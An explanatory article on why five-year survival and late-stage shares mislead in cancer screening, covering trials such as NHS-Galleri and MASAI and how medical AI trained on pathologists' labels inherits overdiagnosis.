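Lead time can raise survival figures even without overdiagnosis. Wegwarth and colleagues describe a group of patients who develop symptoms at 67 and die at 70, so none of them survives five years. If screening finds their cancers at 60 and they still die at 70, five-year survival is 100%. Mortality avoids the distortions from both lead time and overdiagnosis because its denominator is everyone in the population, diagnosed or not.

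### Survival gains across many cancers

*Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?* (Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2000) compared changes in survival and mortality for the 20 most common types of solid tumour in the United States between 1950 and 1995. Five-year survival rose for all 20, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for pancreatic cancer to 50 for prostate cancer. Mortality fell for only 12 and rose for the other eight. The correlation between the change in survival and the change in mortality was 0.00. Survival tended to rise more for cancers whose diagnoses had risen more, with a correlation of 0.49.

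Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, object that mortality also depends on how many people get the disease. Between 1975 and 2000, American mortality from non-Hodgkin's lymphoma rose from 5.6 to 7.9 per 100,000, but diagnoses rose from 11 to 20 per 100,000, so without better treatment mortality should have reached about 10.2. Survival rose from 47% to 70% over the same period, and on this reading much of that gain was real. Maruvka and colleagues therefore compared survival with mortality divided by incidence and found the expected negative correlation (−0.55 in the American data). The economist Frank Lichtenberg re-examined the question using American and Australian data and reached a similar conclusion.

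Dividing deaths by diagnoses corrects for a real increase in disease, but it brings back the distortion from overdiagnosis. In the worked example, deaths per diagnosis fall from 0.6 to 0.2 although nobody's treatment has improved. Maruvka and colleagues acknowledge this, so they repeated the analysis on 35 American cancer types whose incidence had not risen. The link mostly held, which is good evidence that treatment for those cancers improved. They then argue that the gains are probably real for the other cancers too, because they see no reason to expect much more overdiagnosis where incidence rose. This argument is weak, because the incidence of thyroid cancer and melanoma rose largely through overdiagnosis.

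Governments still present survival as a measure of success. According to Asia Business Daily's *One in 19 Koreans Has Experienced Cancer*, South Korea's health ministry announced in January 2026 that five-year survival for all cancers had reached 73.7%, up from 54.2% in 2001–2005, and an official credited early screening and treatment. Thyroid cancer makes up about 12% of Korean diagnoses and nearly all patients survive, so excluding it would lower the overall rate to roughly 70%. Thyroid cancer therefore explains only a small part of the gain. The rest is a mixture of better treatment, lead time and any overdiagnosis of other cancers, whose contributions can't be separated using the survival rate alone.

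The ministry also cited a stronger figure, Korea's cancer mortality of 64.3 per 100,000, compared with 78.6 in Japan and 82.3 in the United States. Overdiagnosis does not lower mortality, though differences in smoking, diet and other causes of cancer may.

### How doctors read the figures

Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed 412 American primary care doctors in 2010 and 2011 to see which statistics persuaded them. Each doctor read about two unnamed screening tests for unnamed cancers. One test raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and the other cut cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. Only the fall in deaths is evidence that a test saves lives. Yet 69% of the doctors said they would definitely recommend the test that improved survival, while 23% said they would definitely recommend the test that reduced deaths.

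Both descriptions were in fact based on prostate cancer. The survival figures came from American registry data for 1975 and 2006, and the death rates from a European screening trial. Doctors were three times as willing to recommend prostate screening when they saw its survival figures as when they saw its effect on deaths.

Part of the difference may be due to the size of the numbers. A gain of 31 percentage points looks more impressive than 0.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 people, even to someone who knows which statistic matters. But the doctors made the same mistake when the researchers asked them directly which statistics prove that screening saves lives. Lower mortality in a randomised trial was accepted as proof by 81%, better survival by 76% and finding more cancers by 47%.

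The researchers then gave the doctors more information about each test. 68% became more likely to recommend the first test after learning that it raised the share of cancers found at stage I from 36% to 54%. For the second test, 62% became more likely to recommend it after learning that it raised diagnoses from 27 to 46 per 1,000 people, although extra diagnoses can be a sign of overdiagnosis. The doctors were answering hypothetical questions and were told nothing about the tests' harms, so they may be more cautious with real patients.

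### Late-stage cancer as a substitute for deaths

Trials that measure deaths usually need tens of thousands of participants and take one to two decades, by which time the test may be out of date. Researchers therefore want an earlier sign that screening works, such as a fall in late-stage cancer.

Late-stage share and late-stage incidence sound alike, but overdiagnosis lowers only the first. The share is the percentage of diagnosed cancers that are late-stage, so it falls when harmless early cancers are added to the total. Incidence is the number of late-stage cancers per head of population, which those extra diagnoses do not change. In the worked example, the share falls from 70% to 23% while the number of late-stage cancers stays at 700.

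Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025), in *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, tested late-stage incidence and the share of cancers diagnosed at a late stage on 57 randomised trials. The effect of screening on deaths from the cancer had a correlation of 0.69 with its effect on late-stage incidence, but only 0.30 with its effect on the late-stage share. On average, screening cut deaths by 12%, late-stage incidence by 13% and the late-stage share by 21%. Rebolj and colleagues advise against using the share as a trial outcome.

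Five of the trials show how the measures can diverge. The changes compare the screened group with the control group.

| Trial | Late-stage share | Late-stage incidence | Deaths from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, chest X-rays for lung cancer | −24% | −2% | +6% |
| Denmark, CT for lung cancer | −41% | +12% | +3% |
| Britain, blood test for prostate cancer | −37% | 0% | −4% |
| United States, CT for lung cancer | −30% | −21% | −16% |
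| Qidong, China, blood tests for liver cancer | −52% | −46% | +1% |

In the Mayo, Danish and British trials, the share of cancers found at a late stage fell substantially, while late-stage incidence and deaths barely changed or rose slightly. The Danish trial was small, so its figures are imprecise, and the British review of deaths came after about ten years. Judged by the late-stage share alone, all three trials would have looked successful. In the large American trial, CT scans did reduce deaths, and both the late-stage share and late-stage incidence also fell.

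Clinicians see the same misleading improvement outside trials. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis* reports that when Taiwanese hospitals promoted CT scans to women, most of whom had never smoked, the scans found more in-situ and stage I lung cancers. The patients did very well, and the late-stage share fell only because more early cancers were found.

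A fall in late-stage incidence can mislead too. In the Qidong trial, screening nearly halved the number of late-stage liver cancers, but just as many people died, because even stage I disease was almost always fatal. Fewer than 10% of patients in either group lived two years. A fall can also mislead when doctors can cure the cancer at a late stage, because finding it earlier may allow gentler treatment but does not prevent a death.

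How well late-stage incidence predicts deaths therefore depends on the type of cancer. Researchers at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) compared the two outcomes in 41 trials, and IARC's *Cancer Screening metrics* (2024) summarises the results. In lung and ovarian cancer, screening reduced late-stage cancer and deaths by similar amounts. In breast cancer, deaths fell much less than late-stage diagnoses, and in colorectal and prostate cancer the two were only weakly related.

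Rebolj and colleagues found a stronger relation for breast cancer, partly because they defined "late" differently. IARC's researchers counted only stages III and IV. Few breast cancers are that advanced at diagnosis, and many of those are in women who skipped screening. Rebolj and colleagues usually included stage II, or any cancer that had reached the lymph nodes, where much of the benefit of mammography probably arises. The usefulness of late-stage incidence therefore depends on the cut-off, and the right cut-off may differ from one cancer to another.

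### The NHS-Galleri trial

These differences between cancers matter most for tests that look for many cancers at once. Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL, checks a blood sample for chemical patterns on DNA shed by tumours. NHS-Galleri, a trial in eight English regions, is the first randomised trial of such a test at this scale. Its main outcome was how often cancers were diagnosed at a late stage. When IARC announced its comparison in 2024, Hilary Robbins, one of the researchers, warned that even a successful result would not guarantee that the test saves lives.

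The trial's designers had accepted that possibility. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* explains that some cancers may be "born to be bad", meaning so aggressive that treatment fails even at an early stage. A blood test may be especially likely to find these cancers because aggressive tumours tend to shed more DNA. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* notes that early cancers found through tumour DNA might have a worse outlook than other early cancers. That would make overdiagnosis less likely, but it would also make early detection less useful.

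Modelling suggested that even a large fall in late-stage cancer might prevent few deaths. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* (Gogebakan, Lange and colleagues, 2025) simulated a trial of the same size under several assumptions about the test. Late-stage cancers fell by 6% to 23% over three years, but cancer deaths fell by only 6% to 9% over five years. Colorectal cancer contributed most to the fall in late-stage diagnoses, and lung cancer most to the fall in deaths.

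Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, report the main results of the trial, which GRAIL funded and helped to design and analyse. The researchers took blood once a year for up to three years from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 when invited. They tested the samples of a randomly chosen half and stored the rest. The main comparison covered 12 types of cancer that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. The designers had expected about 20% fewer stage III and IV cancers in the tested group.

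Testing did not reduce the number of people with stage III or IV cancer. In the main analysis, there were 706 in the tested group and 688 in the control group, a ratio of 1.03 with an uncertainty range of 0.92 to 1.14. A breakdown by stage, which uses slightly different counting rules, explains that result.

| Stage at diagnosis, 12 cancer types | Tested | Not tested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
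| I and II | 647 | 559 | +88 |
| III | 360 | 287 | +73 |
| IV | 341 | 394 | −53 |

The fall in stage IV cancers is the most promising finding. It was 14% across all three rounds, with a range from a 26% reduction to none. The fall grew from 9% in the first round to 26% in the third. Sasieni and colleagues suggest that the test found some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. This is plausible, and a combined count of stages III and IV would hide such a benefit. But the trial's statistical plan did not allow a formal test of this result once the main one failed.

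Even if all 53 of the missing stage IV cancers became stage III cancers, the tested group would still have 20 extra stage III cancers and 88 extra early ones. Some of these will have counterparts in the control group that doctors have not yet found. Others may be overdiagnosed. Sasieni and colleagues say that their data cannot yet separate the two but consider overdiagnosis unlikely, because in earlier studies patients with positive blood tests survived no longer than average. Those were case-control studies, which start with people who already have a diagnosis, so they provide little evidence about tumours that only the blood test would have found.

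The trial would have been a success by the usual detection figures. Screening of all kinds found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group. The early-stage share in the third round was 62.8%, compared with 59.9%. Sasieni and colleagues warn that a higher early-stage share could reflect overdiagnosis and that only a fall in late-stage incidence would count as a favourable result.

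Publicity for the NHS-Galleri trial gave its secondary results more prominence. The trial's announcement was headlined "NHS-Galleri trial reports fewer diagnoses of the most advanced cancers", although its opening sentence also reported that late-stage cancers overall had not fallen. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research told Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, that GRAIL's press release emphasised the stage IV and early-stage figures even though the trial had missed its main goal. He said such findings are "hypothesis-generating, not proof of benefit".

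The researchers plan to analyse deaths three and six years after the last visits. The trial was too small to detect a modest reduction in mortality reliably, so those results may not show whether the test saves lives.

### Longer waits for other patients

Detection figures also leave out people who did not take the test. Everyone with a positive result needs scans, specialist appointments and perhaps a biopsy, and patients with symptoms are waiting for the same services. Mann, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial*, examined whether NHS-Galleri lengthened those waits. They compared the eight regions in the trial with England's other 13, using nearly 1.9 million referrals for suspected lung, upper digestive, and head and neck cancers.

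In the trial regions, the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for an answer rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the first six months, but in the other regions it fell from 28.9% to 26.3%. After adjustment, the trial regions did worse by 3.4 percentage points in the first half-year and 4.8 in the second, after which the difference was no longer statistically significant. Referrals for these cancers also rose faster in the trial regions at first.

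In *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis*, Ranji attributes the delays to a fixed supply of scanners and specialists, and thinks AI diagnosis could cause similar queues if it leads to more testing. But the blood test produced only 722 positive results across all cancers in its first round, while English doctors made an average of nearly 270,000 referrals every six months for the three groups of cancer in the study. So few extra patients can hardly have caused the whole delay. Publicity about the trial may have sent more people to their doctors, or the trial regions may have differed in some other way. Mann and colleagues describe the increase as modest and think it unlikely to have changed the trial's main findings.

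### The popularity paradox

Overdiagnosis also creates satisfied patients. Someone who is treated for a harmless cancer and stays well will naturally believe that the test saved their life, and may urge friends to have it. Welch said in a 2020 interview with Skeptical Inquirer that "the more overdiagnosis screening causes, the more popular screening becomes". The British public health doctors Angela Raffle and Muir Gray called this the popularity paradox.

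In the worked example, 2,000 of the 2,400 survivors never needed treatment. Even when a screening programme prevents deaths, most survivors would have lived without it. The English breast cancer studies imply that for every 1,000 women who attend throughout, screening finds about 56 cancers and prevents 6 to 8 deaths. Roughly one woman in eight with a screen-detected cancer therefore avoids a breast cancer death because of screening. The other seven would have survived anyway, will die of the disease despite screening, or were overdiagnosed, but any of them who are well can reasonably believe that screening saved their lives.

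Public enthusiasm for testing is high. In *Evolving attitudes towards cancer screening*, a 2024 survey of 603 people in the UK, 93% said routine screening is almost always a good idea. About 75% said they would want a test for a cancer that grows so slowly that it will probably never cause a problem. The survey does not show that stories from overdiagnosed patients created this enthusiasm, and it could equally come from advertising, medical advice or fear of cancer.

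Explaining overdiagnosis does not easily change people's minds. When researchers told Korean women about it for *A qualitative study of women's views on overdiagnosis and screening*, 90% said they did not fully understand it, and some refused to believe it. The review *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* found that doctors with strong faith in screening usually regard overdiagnosis as a minor problem, while those who worry about it tend to doubt screening's benefits as well.

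### Lawsuits, money and reputation

Doctors have more to fear from missing a cancer than from finding a harmless one, because a patient whose tumour was missed can sue and use the scan as evidence, while an overdiagnosed patient has no such evidence. This argument is convincing, but the evidence that fear of lawsuits affects cancer testing is mainly testimony from doctors, such as the dermatologists and pathologists who discussed melanoma biopsies. Wegwarth and colleagues did not ask about fear of lawsuits. Performance targets may add to the pressure to test, since American doctors are often graded on how many preventive services they provide, according to IAI's *You can't test your way to health*.

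The financial incentive is better documented. Taiwan's national insurance does not pay for general CT screening for lung cancer, but it does pay for the surgery that follows. Hospitals can therefore offer scans cheaply or free and earn money from the operations. Between 2000 and 2018, annual claims for lung surgery in women rose from about 800 to 8,000. Nearly all of the growth was in keyhole surgery, so some of it may be because operations became easier on patients.

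Patients in Korea paid for thyroid screening themselves, so screening depended on what they could afford. Kang and colleagues divided adults into five income groups and found that screening, diagnoses and surgical complications all increased at each step up in income, but deaths did not. The rates below are per 100,000 adults, except for screening.

| Income group | Screened in two years to mid-2014 | Diagnoses, 2012 | Surgical complications, 2012 | Yearly deaths, 2011–2015 |
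|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 12% | 85 | 15.3 | 1.0 |
| Second | 15% | 100 | 16.4 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 17% | 113 | 18.1 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 20% | 128 | 19.3 | 0.8 |
| Richest fifth | 26% | 148 | 20.6 | 0.7 |

Wealthier people are healthier and can afford more tests, so comparing patients in these groups can easily make screening look effective even if it isn't. Rich Koreans also died less often of lung cancer and stroke, which thyroid scans cannot prevent.

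Fox News' *Most U.S. doctors baffled by cancer screening stats* reports that organisations that promote screening, including the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen, tend to prefer survival rates, which sound more impressive than death rates. Steven Woloshin, a co-author of the survey of doctors that the article covers, says survival rates are a misleading guide to whether screening works.

The extra diagnoses can then become an argument for more screening. *Focusing on overdiagnosis as a driver of too much medicine* points out that a spurious rise in incidence makes people feel more at risk, which strengthens the case for testing them. In the survey, most doctors reacted this way, becoming keener on a test when they learned that it increased diagnoses. Korean policy may be another example. Yearly cancer diagnoses in Korea are 2.8 times as high as in 1999, partly because the population is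 ageing and partly because of thyroid screening. In January 2026, the health ministry's director of public health policy promised more emphasis on prevention and early diagnosis in response to the growing burden of cancer.

Korea's experience also shows that publicity can interrupt this cycle. Between 2013 and 2015, around the time of the campaign against thyroid screening, surgical complications in the richest fifth fell from 22.5 to 10.5 per 100,000, close to the 9.6 in the poorest fifth.

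## What cancer-detecting AI is trained to find

An AI system for detecting cancer learns from many thousands of labelled images, such as mammograms or photographs of moles. The label is usually a pathologist's verdict of cancer or not cancer. The system gives each image a score, and training adjusts its calculations until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. If some of the cancers in the training data were overdiagnosed, the system learns to find more like them.

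A mammography system from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, illustrates each step. Park, Witowski and colleagues (2025) trained its first version on 496,832 exams from 212,487 patients, then tested it at 18 sites (*A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography*).

### How a biopsy becomes a label

The researchers looked for pathology reports written in the 120 days after each exam. They labeled a breast malignant if a biopsy confirmed cancer and benign if a biopsy found something harmless, and a breast could have both labels. They counted breasts with no such report as negative. The training data covered 938,289 breasts, counting a breast again each time it was imaged. Of these, 8,193 had a malignant label and 27,672 a benign one, so at least 96% were negative only because they had no matching biopsy finding.

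DCIS probably counts as cancer under this scheme. *The NYU Breast Cancer Screening Dataset v1.0* (Wu, Phang and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier NYU dataset in which radiologists outlined DCIS in the same colour as invasive cancer. Atypical ductal hyperplasia, an overgrowth that is not cancer, counted as a high-risk but benign finding. The boundary between the two labels falls among the lesions that are hardest to classify. According to *Progress in Medicine* (2015), pathologists agree on 96% of invasive breast cancers but only 48% of benign lesions with atypia.

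The 120-day window is also a choice, and *MammoSeek* (2026), which describes another mammography system, uses 365 days. Suppose a woman has a normal mammogram in January and finds a cancerous lump in September. This is an interval cancer, and it has already caused symptoms. Her January mammogram would be labelled negative with a 120-day window but cancer with a 365-day window. In the NYU data, the later mammogram of the lump can still get a malignant label, but by then the tumour has had eight more months to grow. A harmless tumour that doctors biopsy soon after screening gets a malignant label with either window.

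Some labels do not involve a biopsy. In one of the test sets for *MammoSeek*, a breast counts as positive if radiologists agreed that it looked suspicious.

### Loss, score and cut-off

A loss function measures how far each score is from its label, and training adjusts the system to make the total loss as small as possible. The NYU system uses a standard loss called binary cross-entropy for predicting whether an image shows cancer. If *p* is the score, between 0 and 1, the loss is −ln(*p*) when the label is cancer and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is not. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the label is cancer and 2.30 if it isn't. A second part of the loss depends on how accurately the system locates lesions that radiologists have outlined.

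Averaged over many images, cross-entropy is lowest when each score equals the share of similar images with a cancer label. Suppose 100 mammograms look almost alike, pathologists found cancer in 30 of the women, and 10 of those cancers would have caused harm. The score with the lowest loss is 0.30. A system that scored these images at 0.10, the chance of a harmful cancer, would have a higher loss, and further training would raise the score. The NYU researchers trained their system on equal numbers of images with and without a biopsy finding, so its scores are not actual frequencies, but it still learns to predict the label.

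The researchers kept the version of each model that best ranked cancers above non-cancers. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen breast with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen breast without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The first version of the complete system reached 0.945.

People then choose the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. The NYU team found the lowest score among the 128 breasts with cancer in its test data, set the cut-off slightly below that score, and had the system mark every breast under the cut-off green, meaning that cancer was unlikely. This guaranteed a sensitivity, the share of cancers in the test data that the system finds, of 100%. The test data also left out cancers in exams that the radiologist had originally read as normal, because those tumours might not have been visible, so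 the 100% covers only cancers in exams that a radiologist had already flagged.

When 20 radiologists used the system on 40,603 exams, they recalled 12.6% of women for more tests, up from 11.6% before. Park and colleagues did not examine whether the extra recalls found more cancers or whether patients were better off.

### Why a perfect learner would still overdiagnose

Adamson and Welch (2019) argued in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* that pathologists' diagnoses are a flawed standard for training AI. A slide shows how tissue looked on the day of the biopsy, but not whether the lesion would go on to harm the patient, which is what patients care about. Healthcare IT News quotes them as saying there is "no single right answer" to what constitutes cancer.

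On this argument, better accuracy does not solve the problem, because a system that matched its labels perfectly would classify every overdiagnosed tumour as cancer, and would do so more consistently than any group of doctors. Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, reports Adamson and Welch's concern that the system's speed and low cost could encourage doctors to order more tests. Adamson and Welch add in a Miami Herald opinion article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, that AI will find subtler abnormalities. More biopsies would follow, and pathologists would have to judge more borderline tissue.

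That AI will reproduce overdiagnosis follows from how it is trained, but the claim that it will increase overdiagnosis is a prediction about how hospitals will use it. With a high enough cut-off, the same system could lead to fewer biopsies. In a retrospective test, the NYU system could have avoided 31.7% of unnecessary recalls. But the researchers chose the cut-off for that test so that no labelled cancers would be lost, so it would have reduced false positives and left overdiagnosis unchanged.

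The usual accuracy figures count an overdiagnosed tumour as a correct detection, so they cannot reveal overdiagnosis. *Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, found that none of 12 accuracy studies explicitly reported the degree of overdiagnosis. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) recommends that researchers who lack a proper reference standard report "agreement" instead of accuracy or sensitivity. That wording would make it clearer that a high score means the system matches doctors' opinions.

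### An intermediate category

Adamson and Welch proposed showing each training biopsy to a diverse panel of pathologists and labeling it by whether they all call it cancer, all call it not cancer, or disagree. Doctors could then consider gentler treatment for lesions in the last category. They also suggested that patients whose diagnosis the panel disagreed on should be more optimistic about their prognosis.

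The middle category could be very large. The eight melanoma experts in Haggenmüller and colleagues' study were unanimous on only about half of the suspicious lesions, although some of the disagreements were only about whether a melanoma was invasive. The category also grows with the number of pathologists. If each one independently recognises a clear cancer 95% of the time, all three members of a panel will recognise it about 86% of the time, but all eight members of a larger panel will do so only about 66% of the time. Requiring unanimity would therefore put some dangerous cancers in the middle category, so developers might do better to train on the share of pathologists who diagnosed cancer.

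One pathologist's stated confidence in a diagnosis is a poor substitute for a panel's judgment. Katz, O'Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions*, had at least five pathologists read each of 217 skin lesions and rate their confidence from 1 (most) to 5 (least). For a class made up largely of moderately atypical moles, only 50.8% of diagnoses matched the majority, yet the average confidence rating was 1.8. For ordinary moles and other benign growths, 88.6% matched and the average was 1.2. Pathologists were slightly less confident about the atypical class, but still far more confident than their disagreement warranted.

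Some developers instead merge several pathologists' opinions into one label. For *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, three pathologists read 240 breast biopsies separately and then met to agree on a diagnosis for each. The study kept atypia as a separate class, but its labels did not distinguish slides on which the pathologists had first disagreed from those on which they had agreed from the start.

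A more basic limitation is that disagreement among pathologists identifies doubtful diagnoses, while many overdiagnosed cancers are not in doubt. Pathologists can agree that a small thyroid tumour is papillary carcinoma without knowing whether it would ever have caused harm. A panel also could not tell from slides which women would die of something else before a growing tumour caused symptoms.

The proposal is most promising for thin melanomas and the border between atypia and DCIS, where disagreement is common. Both melanoma teams have made their data available, so researchers could train a three-category system now. They would also need to follow the patients to find out whether the middle category has a better prognosis.

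### People who never had a biopsy

Labels are selective when they exist only for people whom someone chose to test. In mammography, a woman normally has a biopsy only if a radiologist or another doctor thinks something looks wrong. Selective labels also affect the evaluation of a finished system. Park and colleagues checked 1,090 exams that the system had marked green for both breasts but radiologists had recalled, and found four cancers that the system had missed. They could not count cancers in green exams that nobody recalled.

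Labelling untested people as healthy may limit how much overdiagnosis a system learns. Autopsies find in-situ breast cancer often enough that some breasts with negative labels must contain it. Training penalises the system for flagging those breasts, which works against finding disease that doctors do not already find. This protection weakens if a hospital retrains the system on biopsies that the system prompted, because each harmless tumour it found then adds another cancer label.

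For diseases that doctors often miss, the same practice causes the opposite error. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor had asked for it. Many people with abnormal results had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The researchers then trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood results, and used each to pick the 10% of undiagnosed people most worth testing.

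| Condition | Abnormal result but no record | Shortfall in cases found when trained on records |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 29% |

The models trained on records had partly learned who gets diagnosed. Checking a model against later diagnoses can hide this. Among four anaemia models trained on different labels, the one that best predicted future diagnoses was the worst at finding people with abnormal blood results at enrolment.

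But an abnormal result does not prove that someone needs treatment. Of the people with anaemia-range results who remained undiagnosed at a later assessment, only 26% still had a result in that range. Jeong and colleagues say they cannot estimate what finding the extra cases would achieve, so some of the "missed" cases may not have mattered.

A different problem arises when developers train a model only on people who were tested. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients with dangerously blocked arteries. Doctors confirm a blockage by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do only for selected patients. Three models learned to predict which of these patients would then have a stent or bypass, with AUROCs of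 0.740 to 0.770. In emergency visits where patients had neither a catheter nor a stress test, the models' AUROCs for identifying who had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days were between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

An invented example shows how this reversal can happen. Of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 100 have a blockage that the ECG does not show. Doctors use symptoms and blood tests to decide whom to test for a blockage, and they test 90 of these 100 patients but only 45 of the other 900. A blockage is present in 90 of the 135 tested patients (67%) but only 10 of the 865 untested patients (about 1%). A model trained on the tested group learns to associate a normal ECG with a high risk of a blockage.

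The outcomes in the two groups differed, so part of the drop may have other causes. But further tests support the explanation. Models trained on types of heart attack that tend to show up on an ECG kept AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 in untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that mammography could have a similar problem, because some invasive lobular cancers are invisible on a mammogram and doctors find them in other ways. A mammography model still seems unlikely to do worse than chance. In the heart researchers' simulation, that happened only when hidden cases made up more than a third of the total. In the earlier NYU dataset, only 13% of breasts with a malignant finding had no visible cancer on the mammogram. The NYU system also trains on untested women as negatives instead of leaving them out.

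One proposal is to train image-only models on disease that the image clearly shows. In mammography, this could make overdiagnosis worse, because ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) often appears as specks of calcium that are easy to see, but much of it may never cause harm.

### When cost stood in for need

A well-known case of a wrong label in medical AI is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues showed that the algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, which hospitals treated as a measure of need. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than their health justified. The researchers estimated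 that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% of the total.

As with cancer, a model could predict the cost label well and still choose the wrong patients. But the cost label was easier to correct, because hospitals already had records of patients' illnesses, which measure need more directly. They have no records showing which treated cancers would have been harmless without treatment.

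### Training on deaths or progression

The obvious remedy is to label each image by what happened to the patient. One difficulty is that deaths from breast cancer can occur decades after diagnosis, and the first NYU dataset covers exams from 2010 to 2020. By the time developers had complete labels, many of the images would come from outdated machines.

Deaths are also rare. The English figures for women screened from age 50 imply roughly one breast cancer death for every five diagnoses over about 25 years. At that rate, about 1,600 of the 8,193 malignant labels in the NYU training data would correspond to deaths.

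The hardest problem is that doctors treat almost every cancer they find, and even unlimited time and data would not solve it. The table shows how four kinds of tumour found by screening would be labelled.

| What the tumour would do | Pathology label | Label based on death from the cancer | Benefit of early detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cause harm | Cancer | Survived | None |
| Kill, unless treated early | Cancer | Survived | A life saved |
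| Cause symptoms, but remain curable | Cancer | Survived | Perhaps gentler treatment |
| Kill despite early treatment | Cancer | Died | Little or none |

Screening exists mainly to find the second kind of tumour, but neither label distinguishes it from harmless tumours. Both are cancer under the pathology label, and patients with either are counted as survivors under the death label. A system trained on deaths would learn to find cancers that treatment cannot cure, and it could dismiss the ones for which early detection matters most.

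Progression is a better label in principle because it can appear years before death. But that label can come only from patients whose doctors monitor a tumour without treating it. Doctors usually offer monitoring only when they already think the risk is low, so these labels are also selective.

### Predicting which cancers are dangerous

Some AI systems that estimate a woman's future risk of breast cancer predict whether or when she will be diagnosed. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes a commercial product, ProFound AI, whose risk score is the probability of a breast cancer diagnosis within two years. A research model in *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories* (2026) uses a series of past mammograms to predict the time until diagnosis, and its positive cases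 include non-invasive cancer. For both systems, the diagnosis of a harmless tumour at the next mammogram counts the same as the diagnosis of a lethal one.

Research on DCIS addresses harm more directly. *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ*, a 2026 systematic review, describes the main challenge as distinguishing patients who need aggressive treatment from those with low-risk disease. It reports that in 20% to 50% of patients whose biopsy shows DCIS, surgery reveals invasive cancer that the biopsy missed. An AI system that predicted this from images could help doctors decide who needs an operation soon, and surgery provides a training label within weeks. But because that label records only what is already in the breast, it does not show whether pure DCIS would have become invasive later.

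In the Dutch model of breast screening, the overdiagnosed share of DCIS differs little by grade, a rating of how abnormal the cells look. If the model is right, even a system that predicted grade perfectly would do little to separate harmless cases from dangerous ones.

Whether a slow-growing tumour will ever matter depends partly on how long the patient would otherwise live, which the image does not show. Developers could give the model the patient's age and other illnesses without waiting for better cancer labels. But as long as the label is a pathologist's diagnosis, the model will learn to use that information to predict who has cancer, and older women are more likely to have it. Someone would have to estimate life expectancy separately and use it to decide whether finding the tumour is likely to help.

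## AI in breast screening: what the trials measured

Researchers have begun to test AI in working clinics because its accuracy on labelled images does not show whether it helps women who attend screening. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish study and the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Radiologists who used AI found more cancers with far less reading, but it is still uncertain how many of the extra cancers would ever have caused harm.

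### How the MASAI trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. Of these, 172 declined to join the trial, and software randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported screening or standard reading. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every 18 to 24 months, and about half of the participants were under 54.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard group. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher.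 Radiologists looked at the image without these marks first, then switched them on.

The radiologists could see the AI's score throughout. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women, so they often overruled the system.

Like the systems described earlier, Transpara learned from biopsy results. Its training data included more than 10,000 cancers, some marked on older mammograms where radiologists had overlooked a visible tumour. This may help it find cancers that radiologists miss, both dangerous and harmless.

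### The extra cancers

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. That is 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, an increase of 29% (uncertainty range 9% to 51%). The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the standard group's 109,692.

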